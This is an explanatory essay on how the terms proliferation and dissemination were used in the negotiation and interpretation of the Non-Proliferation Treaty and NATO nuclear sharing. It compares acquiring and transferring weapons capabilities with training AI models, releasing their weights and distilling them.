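# Proliferation and dissemination: acquiring a weapons capability versus transferring one, from the nuclear treaties to AI model weights

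## What the two words mean

Nuclear proliferation now usually means the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. A state can build the weapon itself, or it can get the weapon, or the materials and know-how for one, from somebody else. Arms-control treaties put different duties on the two acts. During the 1960s negotiations that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, there was an attempt in Britain to give each act its own word. A lecturer speaking at the time on what such a treaty would mean for civil atomic energy adopted the distinction and credited it to Lord Chalfont, Britain's minister for disarmament from 1964. In this usage, proliferation is making "it" yourself, whatever "it" may be, and dissemination is getting it from someone else.

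The two words name routes by which a technology spreads, and the lecturer applied them to nuclear technology in general as well as to bombs. Most people thought both routes were bad for bombs but wanted both for power stations. Much of what a country learns from running reactors is also useful for weapons, so a government that blocks weapons and encourages nuclear power has to draw a line somewhere between them.

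Governments faced the same two issues, acquisition and transfer, again with biological and chemical weapons. They now face something similar with artificial intelligence (AI), where a company can build a powerful system and either keep it to itself or publish it for anyone to copy.

### Usage in the 1960s

Few people kept to the distinction, and Chalfont didn't either. On 28 July 1965, according to Hansard (1965), the official record of the British Parliament, he told the House of Lords about "the draft of a non-dissemination treaty" that he was discussing with Britain's allies. Lord Brockway, who had asked the question, then asked about guarantees for countries such as India that agreed not to develop nuclear arms. So at least one listener thought the "non-dissemination" treaty would also cover weapons that countries built themselves, and Chalfont did not correct him.

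This wide sense of "dissemination" was already several years old. Shaker (1980), an Egyptian diplomat who sat in the negotiations, begins his history, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, with Ireland, which took the subject to the United Nations in 1958. Frank Aiken, the Irish Minister for External Affairs, wanted a committee to study the dangers of "further dissemination" of nuclear weapons. His delegation proposed amendments to another resolution, asking the nuclear powers not to supply weapons to other states and all other states not to manufacture them. "Dissemination" thus covered both supplying weapons and manufacturing them. Singh (1991), in *Post-War Efforts to Control the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, reports that this was the normal usage until 1965, when the United States began to use its preferred term, "non-proliferation", in international talks. Singh calls the two terms "effectively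 synonymous".

The talks in Geneva bear this out. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Sixteenth Meeting* (1967), the Czechoslovak delegate, Winkler, describes a "non-dissemination treaty" that would cut off two sources of new nuclear states: supply by the existing powers and production at home. Once, in the same speech, Winkler calls it the non-proliferation treaty. Trivedi of India congratulated him on the speech and replied in terms of "non-proliferation", without remarking on the change of word. (India did have a contrast of its own, between the spread of weapons to new states and the growth of the stockpiles that already existed, and it wanted a treaty to deal with both.)

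One Soviet sentence appears to fit Chalfont's scheme, but its wording may well be the interpreter's. In October 1965 the Soviet delegate Fedorenko accused some NATO powers of wanting an agreement on "non-proliferation" that would "make their dissemination legal in fact", as quoted in the Lords (Hansard, 18 November 1965). He was objecting to nuclear sharing inside NATO, which is a case of getting something from someone else. However, Russian ordinarily uses a single noun, *rasprostranenie*, for both English words.

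"Proliferation" eventually became the standard term for both acquiring nuclear weapons and transferring them. Plesset's *Nuclear Power and Nuclear Proliferation*, written during the years of the negotiations, already uses it for any increase in the number of nations with nuclear weapons. Readers of documents from the period therefore have to rely mostly on the verbs (supply, hand over, manufacture, acquire) to tell which sense is meant. The people planning the treaty did distinguish between the two acts. Dombey's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* quotes the report of a conference at Notre Dame that listed two separate aims: that the nuclear powers should not transfer weapons, and that other states should not "build or acquire" them.

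The terms that have lasted classify the spread of weapons by who ends up with them. Horizontal proliferation is spread to new possessors, and vertical proliferation is growth in the arsenals of those who already have them. Singh credits both terms to the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha and adds that "vertical" at first also covered weapons that a nuclear power stationed on another country's soil. In 1958, before France had a bomb, its delegate Jules Moch complained at the United Nations that the nuclear powers were still adding to their stockpiles, which is vertical proliferation. France's own first test, in February 1960, was horizontal proliferation. Neither term specifies how the weapons were acquired, so a state that gets its first bomb is a case of horizontal proliferation whether it buys the bomb or builds it.

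### Four questions to ask of a rule

The two words are not enough to classify a treaty, law or incident, so it is safer to ask four questions about each one. Which act does it cover: making, receiving, giving or helping? Whom does it bind? What passes from one party to the other: the weapon, control over it, the means to make it, or only access to it? Can anybody take back what was passed?

Shaker's chapter on the treaty's basic obligations covers transfer and receipt under one heading, which includes control, and gives manufacture and assistance a heading each. Separating the acts is useful because they affect one another. Aiken argued in 1958 that a state which feared its rival would be given bombs would try to build its own, so there was little hope of a promise not to make them without a promise not to give them. The acts also differ in how easily outsiders can see them. Henry Cabot Lodge,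 for the United States, rejected the Irish amendments partly because nobody could verify that a nuclear power was not handing weapons over. Making a bomb takes reactors or enrichment plants, which are large and hard to hide, while a handover might take only one aircraft.

A rule may bind those who have a capability, those who lack it, or everyone. Most arms-control treaties bind states, which must then control their companies and scientists through national law. Assistance complicates the question of whom to bind, because a country without nuclear weapons can still sell a neighbour the equipment for them. Shaker treats assistance between two non-nuclear-weapon states as a separate problem.

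A transfer often involves less than a whole weapon. In a Lords debate in December 1964, recorded in Hansard as *Disarmament and the Economy*, one peer took up a Soviet complaint that West German technicians would gain more than fifteen years of development in one jump if they had access to the warhead of the American Polaris missile. The peer called this "technical proliferation" and distinguished it from the proliferation of "fingers on the trigger". In present terms, the technicians would be getting the means to make a warhead, while a finger on the trigger is control. The Irish delegation had been moving towards a similar distinction. Its 1958 proposals were about supplying weapons, but its 1959 draft was about handing over control of them, and Aiken later accepted, with regret, that a nuclear power might keep weapons on an ally's territory as long as it kept control.

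The treaty negotiators already had a version of the idea of access. Engineers in the 1960s hoped to use nuclear explosions for very large earthworks. Winkler told the Geneva committee that any state manufacturing nuclear explosives for that purpose was also manufacturing weapons, and suggested that the nuclear powers could provide the explosives instead. Whether that amounts to a transfer depends on custody. If the supplier keeps hold of the device throughout, the customer can use the explosion without ever possessing the device.

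Whether a transfer can be undone depends mostly on what was transferred. A government can bring home a warhead it has stationed abroad, but it cannot take back knowledge. Shaker recounts that the Soviet Union agreed in October 1957 to give China nuclear technology and sample materials, then cancelled the agreement in June 1959 because it feared a nuclear clash with the United States after China's attempt on the island of Quemoy in 1958. The cancellation stopped further help, but Chinese scientists kept what they had already learned, and China exploded its first device in October 1964.

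### Dual-use technology and export control

Dual-use technology has both civil and military uses. The standard example is the power reactor, which produces plutonium, a bomb material, as a by-product of generating electricity. President Lyndon Johnson expected that by 1985 the world's civil reactors would produce enough plutonium for tens of bombs a day. A complete ban on transferring the means to make a weapon would, on a strict reading, have ended trade in civil nuclear power, which no government wanted.

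Export control is the usual compromise: a national rule that requires a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to a foreign recipient, so that officials can check who is buying and why. For instance, hospitals use triggered spark gaps, which are fast high-voltage switches, in machines that break up kidney stones, but these switches can also set off the detonators of a nuclear weapon. A manufacturer can sell them fairly freely at home but needs a licence to ship them to certain countries.

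Two further rules matter for anything made of information. American law counts the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so an engineer can export a design by showing it to a foreign colleague in the same office. Many control regimes also have a public-domain exemption, which frees technology from control once somebody has published it. This exemption is odd if controls are meant to limit who can get something, since it leaves a design controlled when it is sent to one foreign buyer but not when everyone has it. Governments adopted the exemption partly because controls on published material would be futile, and partly because they did not want to require licenses for ordinary science.

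### Models, weights and access

An AI model of the kind at issue here is a very large mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. To train a language model, the developer's computers have it predict each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text, measure the error, and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Further rounds of training reward the model for following instructions and solving problems. Training a frontier model, meaning one among the most capable at a given date, takes a great many specialised chips and accounts for most of the cost of making the model.

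The result is a file that is easy to copy. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. Running the model is harder, because the weights have to be held in the memory of fast chips while it generates text. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model needs at least fifteen of them. A government can easily afford that many, though they would be expensive for a hobbyist. Smaller models can run on a laptop.

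Most people who use a frontier model have access to it but never hold its weights. They send a request to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, the model runs there, and the answer comes back. The developer can refuse some requests, keep records and close accounts. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights online for anyone to download, and can't cut off anyone who has downloaded them. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model privately and train it further, including in ways that remove its refusals. The developer may still keep back the training data and code, so recipients have the trained model but not necessarily what they would need to reproduce it.

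Distillation falls between proliferation and dissemination. Someone with ordinary access asks one model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The second model gains part of the first one's ability, although no weights have been transferred. The developer can cut off the account when it notices, but the user keeps the answers already collected, much as China kept Soviet know-how.

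A model is not itself a weapon, and nearly all use of models has nothing to do with weapons. The same weights are used whether someone asks for help with chemistry homework or with a nerve agent. People call a model weapons-relevant when it can give real help with cyberattacks or with making biological or chemical weapons. A model that advises on a pathogen supplies know-how to a person who must still get the materials and do the laboratory work, so it belongs with the means to make weapons. In a cyberattack, the model can do much of the work itself, by finding a flaw in a program and writing the code that exploits it, so it is much closer to being a weapon.

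Building a frontier model may be like making a weapon, and releasing its weights like transferring one. This hypothesis can be tested against what has happened with model releases, export rules and hosted access. One similarity already supports it: training, like bomb-making, is slow, expensive and dependent on scarce equipment, and someone who receives the weights skips nearly all of that process.

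The comparison between nuclear weapons and model weights could fail in several ways. A developer that publishes weights still has them, unlike a state that hands over a warhead. Publication also makes the weights available to everyone rather than to a chosen recipient. AI developers are mostly companies, which the nuclear treaties reach only through their governments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on a fairly clear event, since it defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. No comparable event marks when a model becomes capable enough to matter. Developers have to estimate that from tests, and a model at the frontier one year may be well behind it the next.

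## The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its parties into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer their weapons to anyone or help countries without them build their own. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to accept or build nuclear weapons. The outline of this bargain predates the treaty and comes from Ireland's campaign at the United Nations, which took four sessions of the General Assembly to win unanimous support.

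### From the Irish resolution to the treaty text

Ireland's 1959 resolution had only asked a disarmament committee to look into the problem. Its 1960 resolution called on nuclear powers to stop handing over control of weapons, and the information needed to make them, at once and voluntarily, until governments could negotiate a permanent agreement. It called on states without weapons to refrain from making them on the same basis. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution, *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1960), by 68 votes to none, with 26 abstentions. The United States abstained. It repeated its 1958 objection about verification, and added that the nuclear powers could not expect others to go without weapons indefinitely while refusing to halt their own build-up. Shaker points out that India and many others later made the second argument in the treaty negotiations,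 by which time the United States had dropped it.

On 4 December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 1665 (XVI), which called on all states to seek an international agreement with two sets of promises (UN General Assembly, 1961). Nuclear states would not relinquish control of their weapons or pass on the information needed to manufacture them, and the other states would neither manufacture weapons nor "otherwise acquire control" of them. According to an account in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the Irish delegation sidestepped French objections by having the text passed by acclamation. Some secondary sources give the resolution's number as 1576, which is the number of a 1960 resolution with the same title.

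The word "control" was included so that the Americans could vote for the resolution while keeping nuclear weapons in Europe for their allies to use in wartime. Shaker also notes that, under the resolution, nuclear powers could still pass information and even weapons to each other, and a country that was advanced in nuclear research but had no weapons could still tell a neighbour how to make them.

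By the mid-1960s the main worry was countries that could build a bomb without anyone's help. CSSS JMCNS's *NPT Briefing Book* (2019) lists the states that observers then thought capable of following France and China within ten years: Australia, Canada, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, India, Israel, South Korea and Taiwan. Many commentators assumed that a country able to build the bomb would do so.

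The United States submitted a draft treaty to the Eighteen-Nation Committee in Geneva on 17 August 1965, and the Soviet Union submitted its own to the General Assembly on 24 September. The American draft barred nuclear states from transferring weapons into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state, or doing anything else to increase the number of states or organisations with independent power to use them. The Soviet draft also barred them from giving other states any share in owning, controlling or using the weapons, because Moscow wanted to stop a planned NATO nuclear force. Most of the argument over the next year was about this difference.

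Two less-noticed rules in these drafts matter more for the question of who may help whom, though neither is in the final treaty. Both drafts would have barred non-nuclear states from helping others to make weapons, and the Soviet draft would have extended its ban on manufacture to cover preparations for it.

While the two powers argued, the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee drew up five principles for any treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted them on 19 November 1965 in resolution 2028 (XX), *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons*, by 93 votes to none, with five abstentions. The treaty should have no loopholes that might let anyone "proliferate, directly or indirectly, nuclear weapons in any form". It should also balance the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear powers, be a step towards disarmament, have workable provisions to make it effective, and leave regions free to set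 up nuclear-weapon-free zones.

Pakistan abstained and complained that the principles were so vague they sounded like platitudes. The complaint was fair, but the vagueness was also why the resolution passed. The sponsors had negotiated almost daily with both Washington and Moscow, and each government could read the text its own way. The Soviet delegate said the loophole to close was West German access to nuclear weapons. The American delegate said the American draft had no loopholes. India thought "proliferate" also covered the growth of existing arsenals.

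American and Soviet officials settled most of their differences in private talks that began in the autumn of 1966. On 24 August 1967 they presented identical drafts in Geneva, with Articles I and II in their final wording. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970.

### Articles I and II, clause by clause

Article I binds the nuclear-weapon states, meaning the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They first promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosive devices or control over either "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the official text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

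The phrase "any recipient whatsoever" in Article I is broader than the wording of the 1965 drafts, which did not stop one nuclear power from giving weapons to another. It also covers alliances, private persons and the United Nations itself, so it rules out a UN peace force with nuclear weapons. In 1962 the United States had wanted to keep that option open for the last stages of a general disarmament plan, while the Soviet Union had wanted to exclude it.

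The United States told its allies that "nuclear weapons" meant bombs and warheads. The clause therefore does not cover a missile without a warhead, and the United States could keep supplying Britain with Polaris missiles, for which Britain made its own warheads.

The treaty covers "other nuclear explosive devices" because of plans to use nuclear explosions for earthworks. Brazil told the Geneva committee that it did not want weapons but would not give up the right to make nuclear explosives for large engineering works. It compared a ban to asking peaceful countries not to produce dynamite. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed with the Czechoslovak delegate, Winkler, that any such explosive was also a weapon. Article V instead offers non-nuclear states the benefits of the explosions while a nuclear power keeps custody of the device.

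The treaty does not define "control". Shaker adopts a definition from the law professor Eric Stein, under which a nuclear-weapon state must keep physical custody of its weapons, must not give anyone enough access to take them away, and must keep the final decision to fire. The state may still station them in an ally's territory.

The word "indirectly" covers transfers through a middleman. Switzerland took it to mean supply through a third state, whether or not that state was a party to the treaty. Gerard Smith, director of the American disarmament agency, gave the Senate much the same explanation in 1969, saying that the word was there to prevent evasion, as in many American laws.

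In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states also undertake "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. The verbs "encourage" and "induce" come from similar language in the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The promise covers help to any non-nuclear-weapon state, including those outside the treaty. It is hard to apply in practice because almost any nuclear assistance could be useful to a weapons programme. Shaker answers that inspecting peaceful assistance shows what most of it is for.

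Article I binds governments. In September 1967 the United Arab Republic (as Egypt then called itself) proposed that each nuclear-weapon state also be required to ensure that no person, company or public body under its jurisdiction took part in a forbidden act. Its delegate argued that private firms played a large part in the arms business, and that such an important treaty should not depend on differences between national legal systems. Nigeria proposed a similar duty for every party. The Soviet Union replied that the existing wording was broad enough, and the United States said that its own law already kept weapons work under government control. The two countries, which had sponsored the draft, did not change the text. Shaker considers a government responsible under general international law if one of its companies breaks the treaty, but that is a weaker safeguard than a duty to police companies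 in advance.

Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to receive nuclear weapons, or control over them, from anyone, and not to manufacture "or otherwise acquire" them. They also undertake not to "seek or receive any assistance" in manufacturing them, so a government breaks the treaty by asking for help, even if no one agrees to provide it.

### Which acts the two articles leave free

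The table shows what each class of party may do under Articles I and II. "No express duty" means neither article mentions the act, although another rule may affect it.

| Act | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| Making nuclear weapons | Free to continue | Forbidden |
| Handing over a weapon or control of it | Forbidden, whoever the recipient | No express duty, but they may not have one to give |
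| Receiving a weapon or control of it | No express duty, but no nuclear-weapon party may give one | Forbidden, whoever the giver |
| Helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to make weapons | Forbidden | No express duty |
| Helping a nuclear-weapon state to make weapons | No express duty | No express duty |
| Seeking or receiving help to make weapons | No express duty | Forbidden |

The treaty's two sponsors deliberately left nuclear-weapon states free to keep making weapons. Both held that a non-proliferation treaty could not wait for agreement on halting the arms race, and they could cite the Irish resolution, under which only states without nuclear weapons were to give up making them. In exchange, the other states got a promise of negotiations on disarmament, in Article VI, and the promises about peaceful technology.

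Nuclear-weapon states may also help each other, as long as they do not hand over a finished weapon. American officials told the Senate that the treaty would allow continued cooperation with Britain on weapons information, non-nuclear parts and nuclear material. A 1958 American law allowed such help only for allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Only Britain qualified at first, but the briefing book records similar arrangements with France in the 1970s. India objected that such help could let a less advanced nuclear power catch up. Japan argued that the absence of a ban did not authorise such help and that self-restraint would be in the spirit of the treaty, but neither country's objection changed the text.

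The NPT also allows non-nuclear-weapon states to help nuclear-weapon states, for example by selling them uranium for warheads. Canada had uranium to sell but chose to supply it only for peaceful purposes. The treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone is stricter and forbids its parties to encourage or take part in anyone's manufacture of nuclear weapons.

### Help from one non-nuclear state to another

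The gap that caused the most trouble concerns one state without nuclear weapons helping another to get them. If both are parties to the treaty, the gap does little harm, because the recipient breaks Article II. But if the recipient has stayed outside the treaty, Article II doesn't bind it, and the treaty doesn't expressly forbid the other state to help.

The United Arab Republic (UAR) tried to close this gap in September 1967 by adding to Article II the duty, already in Article I, not to assist, encourage or induce. Its delegate described a party with aggressive designs that helped an outsider get the bomb. This would defeat the whole purpose of the treaty, but the party could claim not to have broken its letter. Elizabeth Young, a British writer on arms control, thought he had Israel or South Africa in mind. Canada called the loophole theoretical. The UAR delegate answered that what is theoretical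 at one time and place may be practical at another, and that the loophole would take very few words to fix.

Britain worried that any change to Articles I and II would bring further complications. The Soviet Union and the United States gave two reasons for refusing. The first was that they would regard such help as a violation anyway. The Americans explained that everyone would presume the helper was developing weapons for itself. The second was that Article III, paragraph 2, requires every party that exports nuclear material or equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state to insist on inspection.

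Both reasons are weak. Young found the presumption about the helper's motives "a little unworldly", because a government that had decided to build a bomb could hire help abroad and leave the treaty at the last moment. She also quoted the American delegate's admission that the treaty permitted whatever it did not specifically prohibit. Mason Willrich, an American lawyer who wrote a book on the treaty, noticed that the export rule covers only supplies "for peaceful purposes". Read literally, it requires inspection of uranium sold for a power station but not of uranium sold for a bomb. He therefore saw nothing in the text that legally barred a non-nuclear party from supplying material for an outsider's weapons programme.

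Willrich suspected that the sponsors refused such a small change because they feared it would lead to a larger one. Once they had agreed to stop non-nuclear states from helping each other, someone might have asked them to stop non-nuclear states from helping nuclear-weapon states as well. He still found the refusal hard to justify, since the two powers did not disagree about what the treaty ought to mean.

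Shaker, whose own delegation had proposed the amendment, gives the sponsors' statements considerable weight because they wrote the text, but concludes that the statements are no substitute for a precise legal prohibition. He calls the loophole dangerous and recommends amending the treaty. A party that helped a country outside the treaty build a bomb would probably be breaking the treaty as its drafters understood it, but would have a respectable argument from the wording. The gap is narrower now than in 1967 because few countries are still outside the treaty.

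### Peaceful technology under Articles III and IV

Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs these safeguards, which are accounts and inspections meant to show that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

Paragraph 2 restricts two kinds of exports, according to the copy of the treaty that the IAEA circulates. The first is nuclear material, which includes "source" material such as natural uranium and "special fissionable" material such as plutonium and enriched uranium. The second is equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material. A party may provide either to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes only if safeguards apply to the nuclear material involved, whether or not that state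 has joined the treaty.

The rule does not cover everything a bomb-maker needs. A vacuum pump with many ordinary uses is not "especially designed or prepared" for enrichment, and exporters later had to agree on lists of what the phrase includes. The rule also does not mention drawings or advice, although the Irish resolution had named information. A nuclear-weapon state that passes on a weapon design breaks its promise in Article I not to assist "in any way", but non-nuclear-weapon states make no matching promise.

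Article IV, by contrast, protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they conform with Articles I and II. All parties also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for these purposes, and those able to do so must cooperate in developing peaceful uses, with particular regard to the needs of developing countries.

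Governments had good reasons to want both articles, but together the articles put the same equipment in two categories. Uranium enrichment is the clearest case. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. An ordinary power reactor needs about 3 per cent, and a weapon about 90 per cent. Most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning, when there is a great deal of unwanted uranium-238 to remove. According to the briefing book, going from 0.7 to 1 per cent can take as much effort as going from 10 to 90. A country that enriches uranium for reactors has done much of the work needed for a bomb, and it can use the same type of centrifuge for the rest.

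Plutonium raises a similar difficulty. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium. The owner can then use the plutonium in new fuel or, if its composition is suitable, in a weapon.

Under Article IV, a country that requests an enrichment plant is seeking technology it has a right to develop, and its suppliers have promised to facilitate exchange. Its neighbours also have reason to worry about the request, and Articles I and III give suppliers reason to question it. The treaty relies mainly on inspection to distinguish peaceful programmes from attempts to acquire a weapons capability, but inspection developed more slowly than nuclear trade. President Eisenhower proposed sharing civil nuclear technology in December 1953. The IAEA first applied safeguards in 1959, to Canadian uranium for a research reactor in Japan. Its standard procedures of 1968,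 the year the treaty opened for signature, still did not cover enrichment plants.

Even perfect inspection would not remove the knowledge engineers gain by running the plant. A party can leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It could therefore develop its skills while complying with the treaty, then withdraw and use them to build weapons.

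### What counts as "manufacture"

In February 1966, Alva Myrdal, Sweden's delegate in Geneva, asked the committee at what point a country that may lawfully enrich uranium and separate plutonium starts to manufacture a weapon. She called manufacture a long ladder with many rungs. A ban on only the final act would come too late, after a long series of decisions. A ban that reached back to politicians' first thoughts or to laboratory research would be intrusive and hard to enforce. She asked whether the committee could set the prohibition at a rung in between.

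They did not find one. The Soviet draft's ban on preparing to manufacture might have worked, but the final text uses only the word "manufacture" and does not define it. The rule on assistance also leaves out preparations. The American amendments of 1966 had barred help with them, but the treaty bars only help with manufacture. Shaker concludes that a non-nuclear-weapon state may seek help with any activity that falls short of manufacture, which makes the meaning of the word even more important.

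Countries with civil nuclear industries wanted a narrow definition of "manufacture". In November 1967 Switzerland sent the treaty's two sponsors a memorandum stating its understanding that manufacture did not include mining uranium, enriching it, extracting plutonium, or making fuel elements or heavy water, when the purpose was civil. Japan later proposed its own list of research facilities to exempt, including some used for fast reactor and nuclear fusion research.

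The fullest American answer on what counts as "manufacture" came in 1968 from William Foster, then head of the disarmament agency, in material for the Senate's treaty hearings. He did not think a comprehensive definition was possible, so he proposed looking at purpose. Evidence that a country was doing something in order to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach. Building an experimental prototype would count as manufacture, as would making components usable only in a nuclear explosive. Under safeguards, a country could enrich uranium or stockpile fissionable material for a peaceful programme, develop plutonium-fuelled reactors, and even research plutonium metal without any of this being a breach in itself.

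This test has a clear advantage over waiting for a finished bomb, because a government already breaks Article II if it machines the core of a weapon but leaves it unassembled, or builds a prototype but never tests it. However, purpose is hard to prove. Outsiders must infer a government's intentions from documents, purchases and the pattern of its work, and a careful government can put off the activities that have no civil explanation until the very end. Foster acknowledged that safeguards would not settle the question by themselves, although they would help to allay suspicion.

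Iran, the current example, has enriched uranium to near weapons grade and insists that its programme is civilian. Under Foster's test, this enrichment is evidence about purpose, though it does not automatically count as manufacture. A government that enriches far beyond what its reactors need has more to explain. Article III separately requires Iran to admit inspectors, and a country can break that duty without making any part of a weapon.

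### Membership and the 2026 review conference

The treaty now has 191 parties, more than almost any other arms-control agreement. France and China stayed out until 1992. South Africa built a small arsenal, dismantled it and joined in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. They could build or buy these weapons without breaking Article II, which binds only parties. The treaty originally had a term of 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

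North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and is the only party to have announced its withdrawal. It first gave notice in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, but suspended the notice in June, a day before it was due to take effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again and argued that it needed to wait only one more day. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, using plutonium from a reactor it had built at Yongbyon. Other governments have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The 2011 summary *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* lists 188 parties and explicitly excludes North Korea, while the current figure of 191 includes it.

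The members meet roughly every five years to review how the treaty is working. At the first conference, in 1975, they declared that all parties had faithfully observed Articles I and II. Agreement has since become rare. They last adopted a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026), and the 2015 and 2022 conferences both ended without one.

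The 2026 conference opened in New York on 27 April and ended on 22 May, again without agreement. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the United States and Iran clashed from the start. American and Israeli airstrikes on 28 February had begun a war that President Trump said was meant to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The United States called Iran a "prolific treaty violator". Iran replied that the attacks on its nuclear sites were illegal. It had not let inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not say who had blocked the final text.

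By then the text had little substance left to block. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) describes what negotiators had removed. The first draft had referred to Iran's "non-compliance" with its obligations. The last said only that Iran must never develop nuclear weapons, and that statement was in brackets to show that delegations still disagreed. Negotiators had also cut the expressions of concern about North Korea's programme and a direct call for Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February.

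Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that a single regional issue caused the deadlock, as in 2015 and 2022, and that review conferences should not focus on such issues even if they cannot ignore them. This diagnosis may be too narrow, since Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The failure did not change anyone's legal duties, because the treaty remains in force whether or not a conference agrees on a document. But the members again left without a common position on Iran's programme or North Korea's.

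## Nuclear sharing in NATO

During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear weapons in Western Europe and trained its allies' forces to deliver some of them in a war. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids a nuclear power to transfer its weapons or control over them. Governments therefore had to decide whether storing a weapon in a vault on an ally's air base, for delivery by the ally's aircraft, counted as a transfer.

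The answer depends on three things that usually go together. Possession is physical custody of the weapon. Control is the power to order its use and make the order work. Use is delivering it to a target. In a national nuclear force, one government has all three. NATO splits them: American soldiers guard the bomb, the American President decides whether to release it, and a Belgian or German pilot would drop it. (A customer who runs an AI model on the developer's servers is in a similarly split position, with use but not possession.)

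### The Multilateral Force

The most ambitious sharing plan followed from the United States' cancellation of its Skybolt missile in 1962. Britain had been counting on the air-launched missile to keep its ageing bombers useful. President Kennedy and the British Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, then met at Nassau in the Bahamas and agreed that Britain would instead get Polaris submarine missiles, without warheads. Britain would assign them to NATO but could use them alone if "supreme national interests" were at stake.

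Kennedy offered France the same missiles. Shaker recounts that President de Gaulle refused them in January 1963 because France had neither the submarines nor the warheads for them and wanted an atomic force of its own. De Gaulle also doubted that a country could withdraw its part from a joint force during a nuclear war without paralysing the rest.

West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. American officials worried that it would feel excluded and move closer to France, or eventually want its own bomb. In March 1963 they proposed the Multilateral Force (MLF), a fleet that West Germany could join. By late 1964 the plan was for 25 surface ships, each carrying eight Polaris missiles with a range of 2,500 miles. Sailors from at least three countries would crew each ship, and no country would contribute more than 40 per cent of the total. West Germany would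 pay close to 70 per cent of the European share. The US Navy tried out a mixed crew on one of its ships.

The planners left open who would decide to fire, partly on purpose, because it was the hardest political question. At first the United States and the other main participants would probably each have had a veto. But Lyndon Johnson, then Vice-President, said in November 1963 that evolution towards European control was "by no means excluded". Robert Bowie, often credited with the idea of the force, also expected the unanimity rule to give way in time. The prospect of losing the American veto was awkward, because that veto was the main reason for thinking the force harmless.

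### The charge of dissemination

The Soviet Union and its allies argued that the MLF would give West Germany nuclear weapons by stages. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and First Meeting* (1964), the Bulgarian delegate, Lukanov, called the fleet a joint American and West German force in all but name, and "a first but a sure step" towards dissemination. His best evidence was a newspaper statement by West Germany's defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, that once the fleet was militarily important, its members should demand that the Americans give up their veto and accept majority voting. Lukanov added that West Germany had already got rid of the 1954 limits on its conventional forces one by one.

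The West replied that no new state would control a weapon. No member could fire the missiles alone or withdraw its share of the fleet, and firing them would require the consent of the American President and an agreed number of other members. American delegates also argued that the MLF would help prevent proliferation, because a country with a part in a joint force would have less reason to build its own weapons. They reminded the Soviet Union that China was the only country to have started a weapons programme with a nuclear power's help.

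Britain's delegate, Sir Paul Mason, argued that anyone worried about the fleet should want a treaty quickly, because later NATO arrangements would have to conform to it. Lukanov complained that this invited a race. According to the North Atlantic Council's records for July 1965, West Germany's representative instead asked the alliance to settle its own nuclear problem before a treaty was concluded, because a treaty would give Moscow a new way to obstruct a settlement.

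In judging whether the MLF would spread nuclear weapons, the West counted governments that could fire them independently, while the Soviet Union counted governments that shared in owning and handling them. The MLF would add none by the Western count, at least at the start, but several by the Soviet one. Soviet delegates also asked what would happen to the American veto if America's partners refused to recognise it in a crisis or found a way to open the locks, or if NATO dissolved. The Americans answered that both superpowers already depended on each other's self-restraint, which was true but did not settle the matter.

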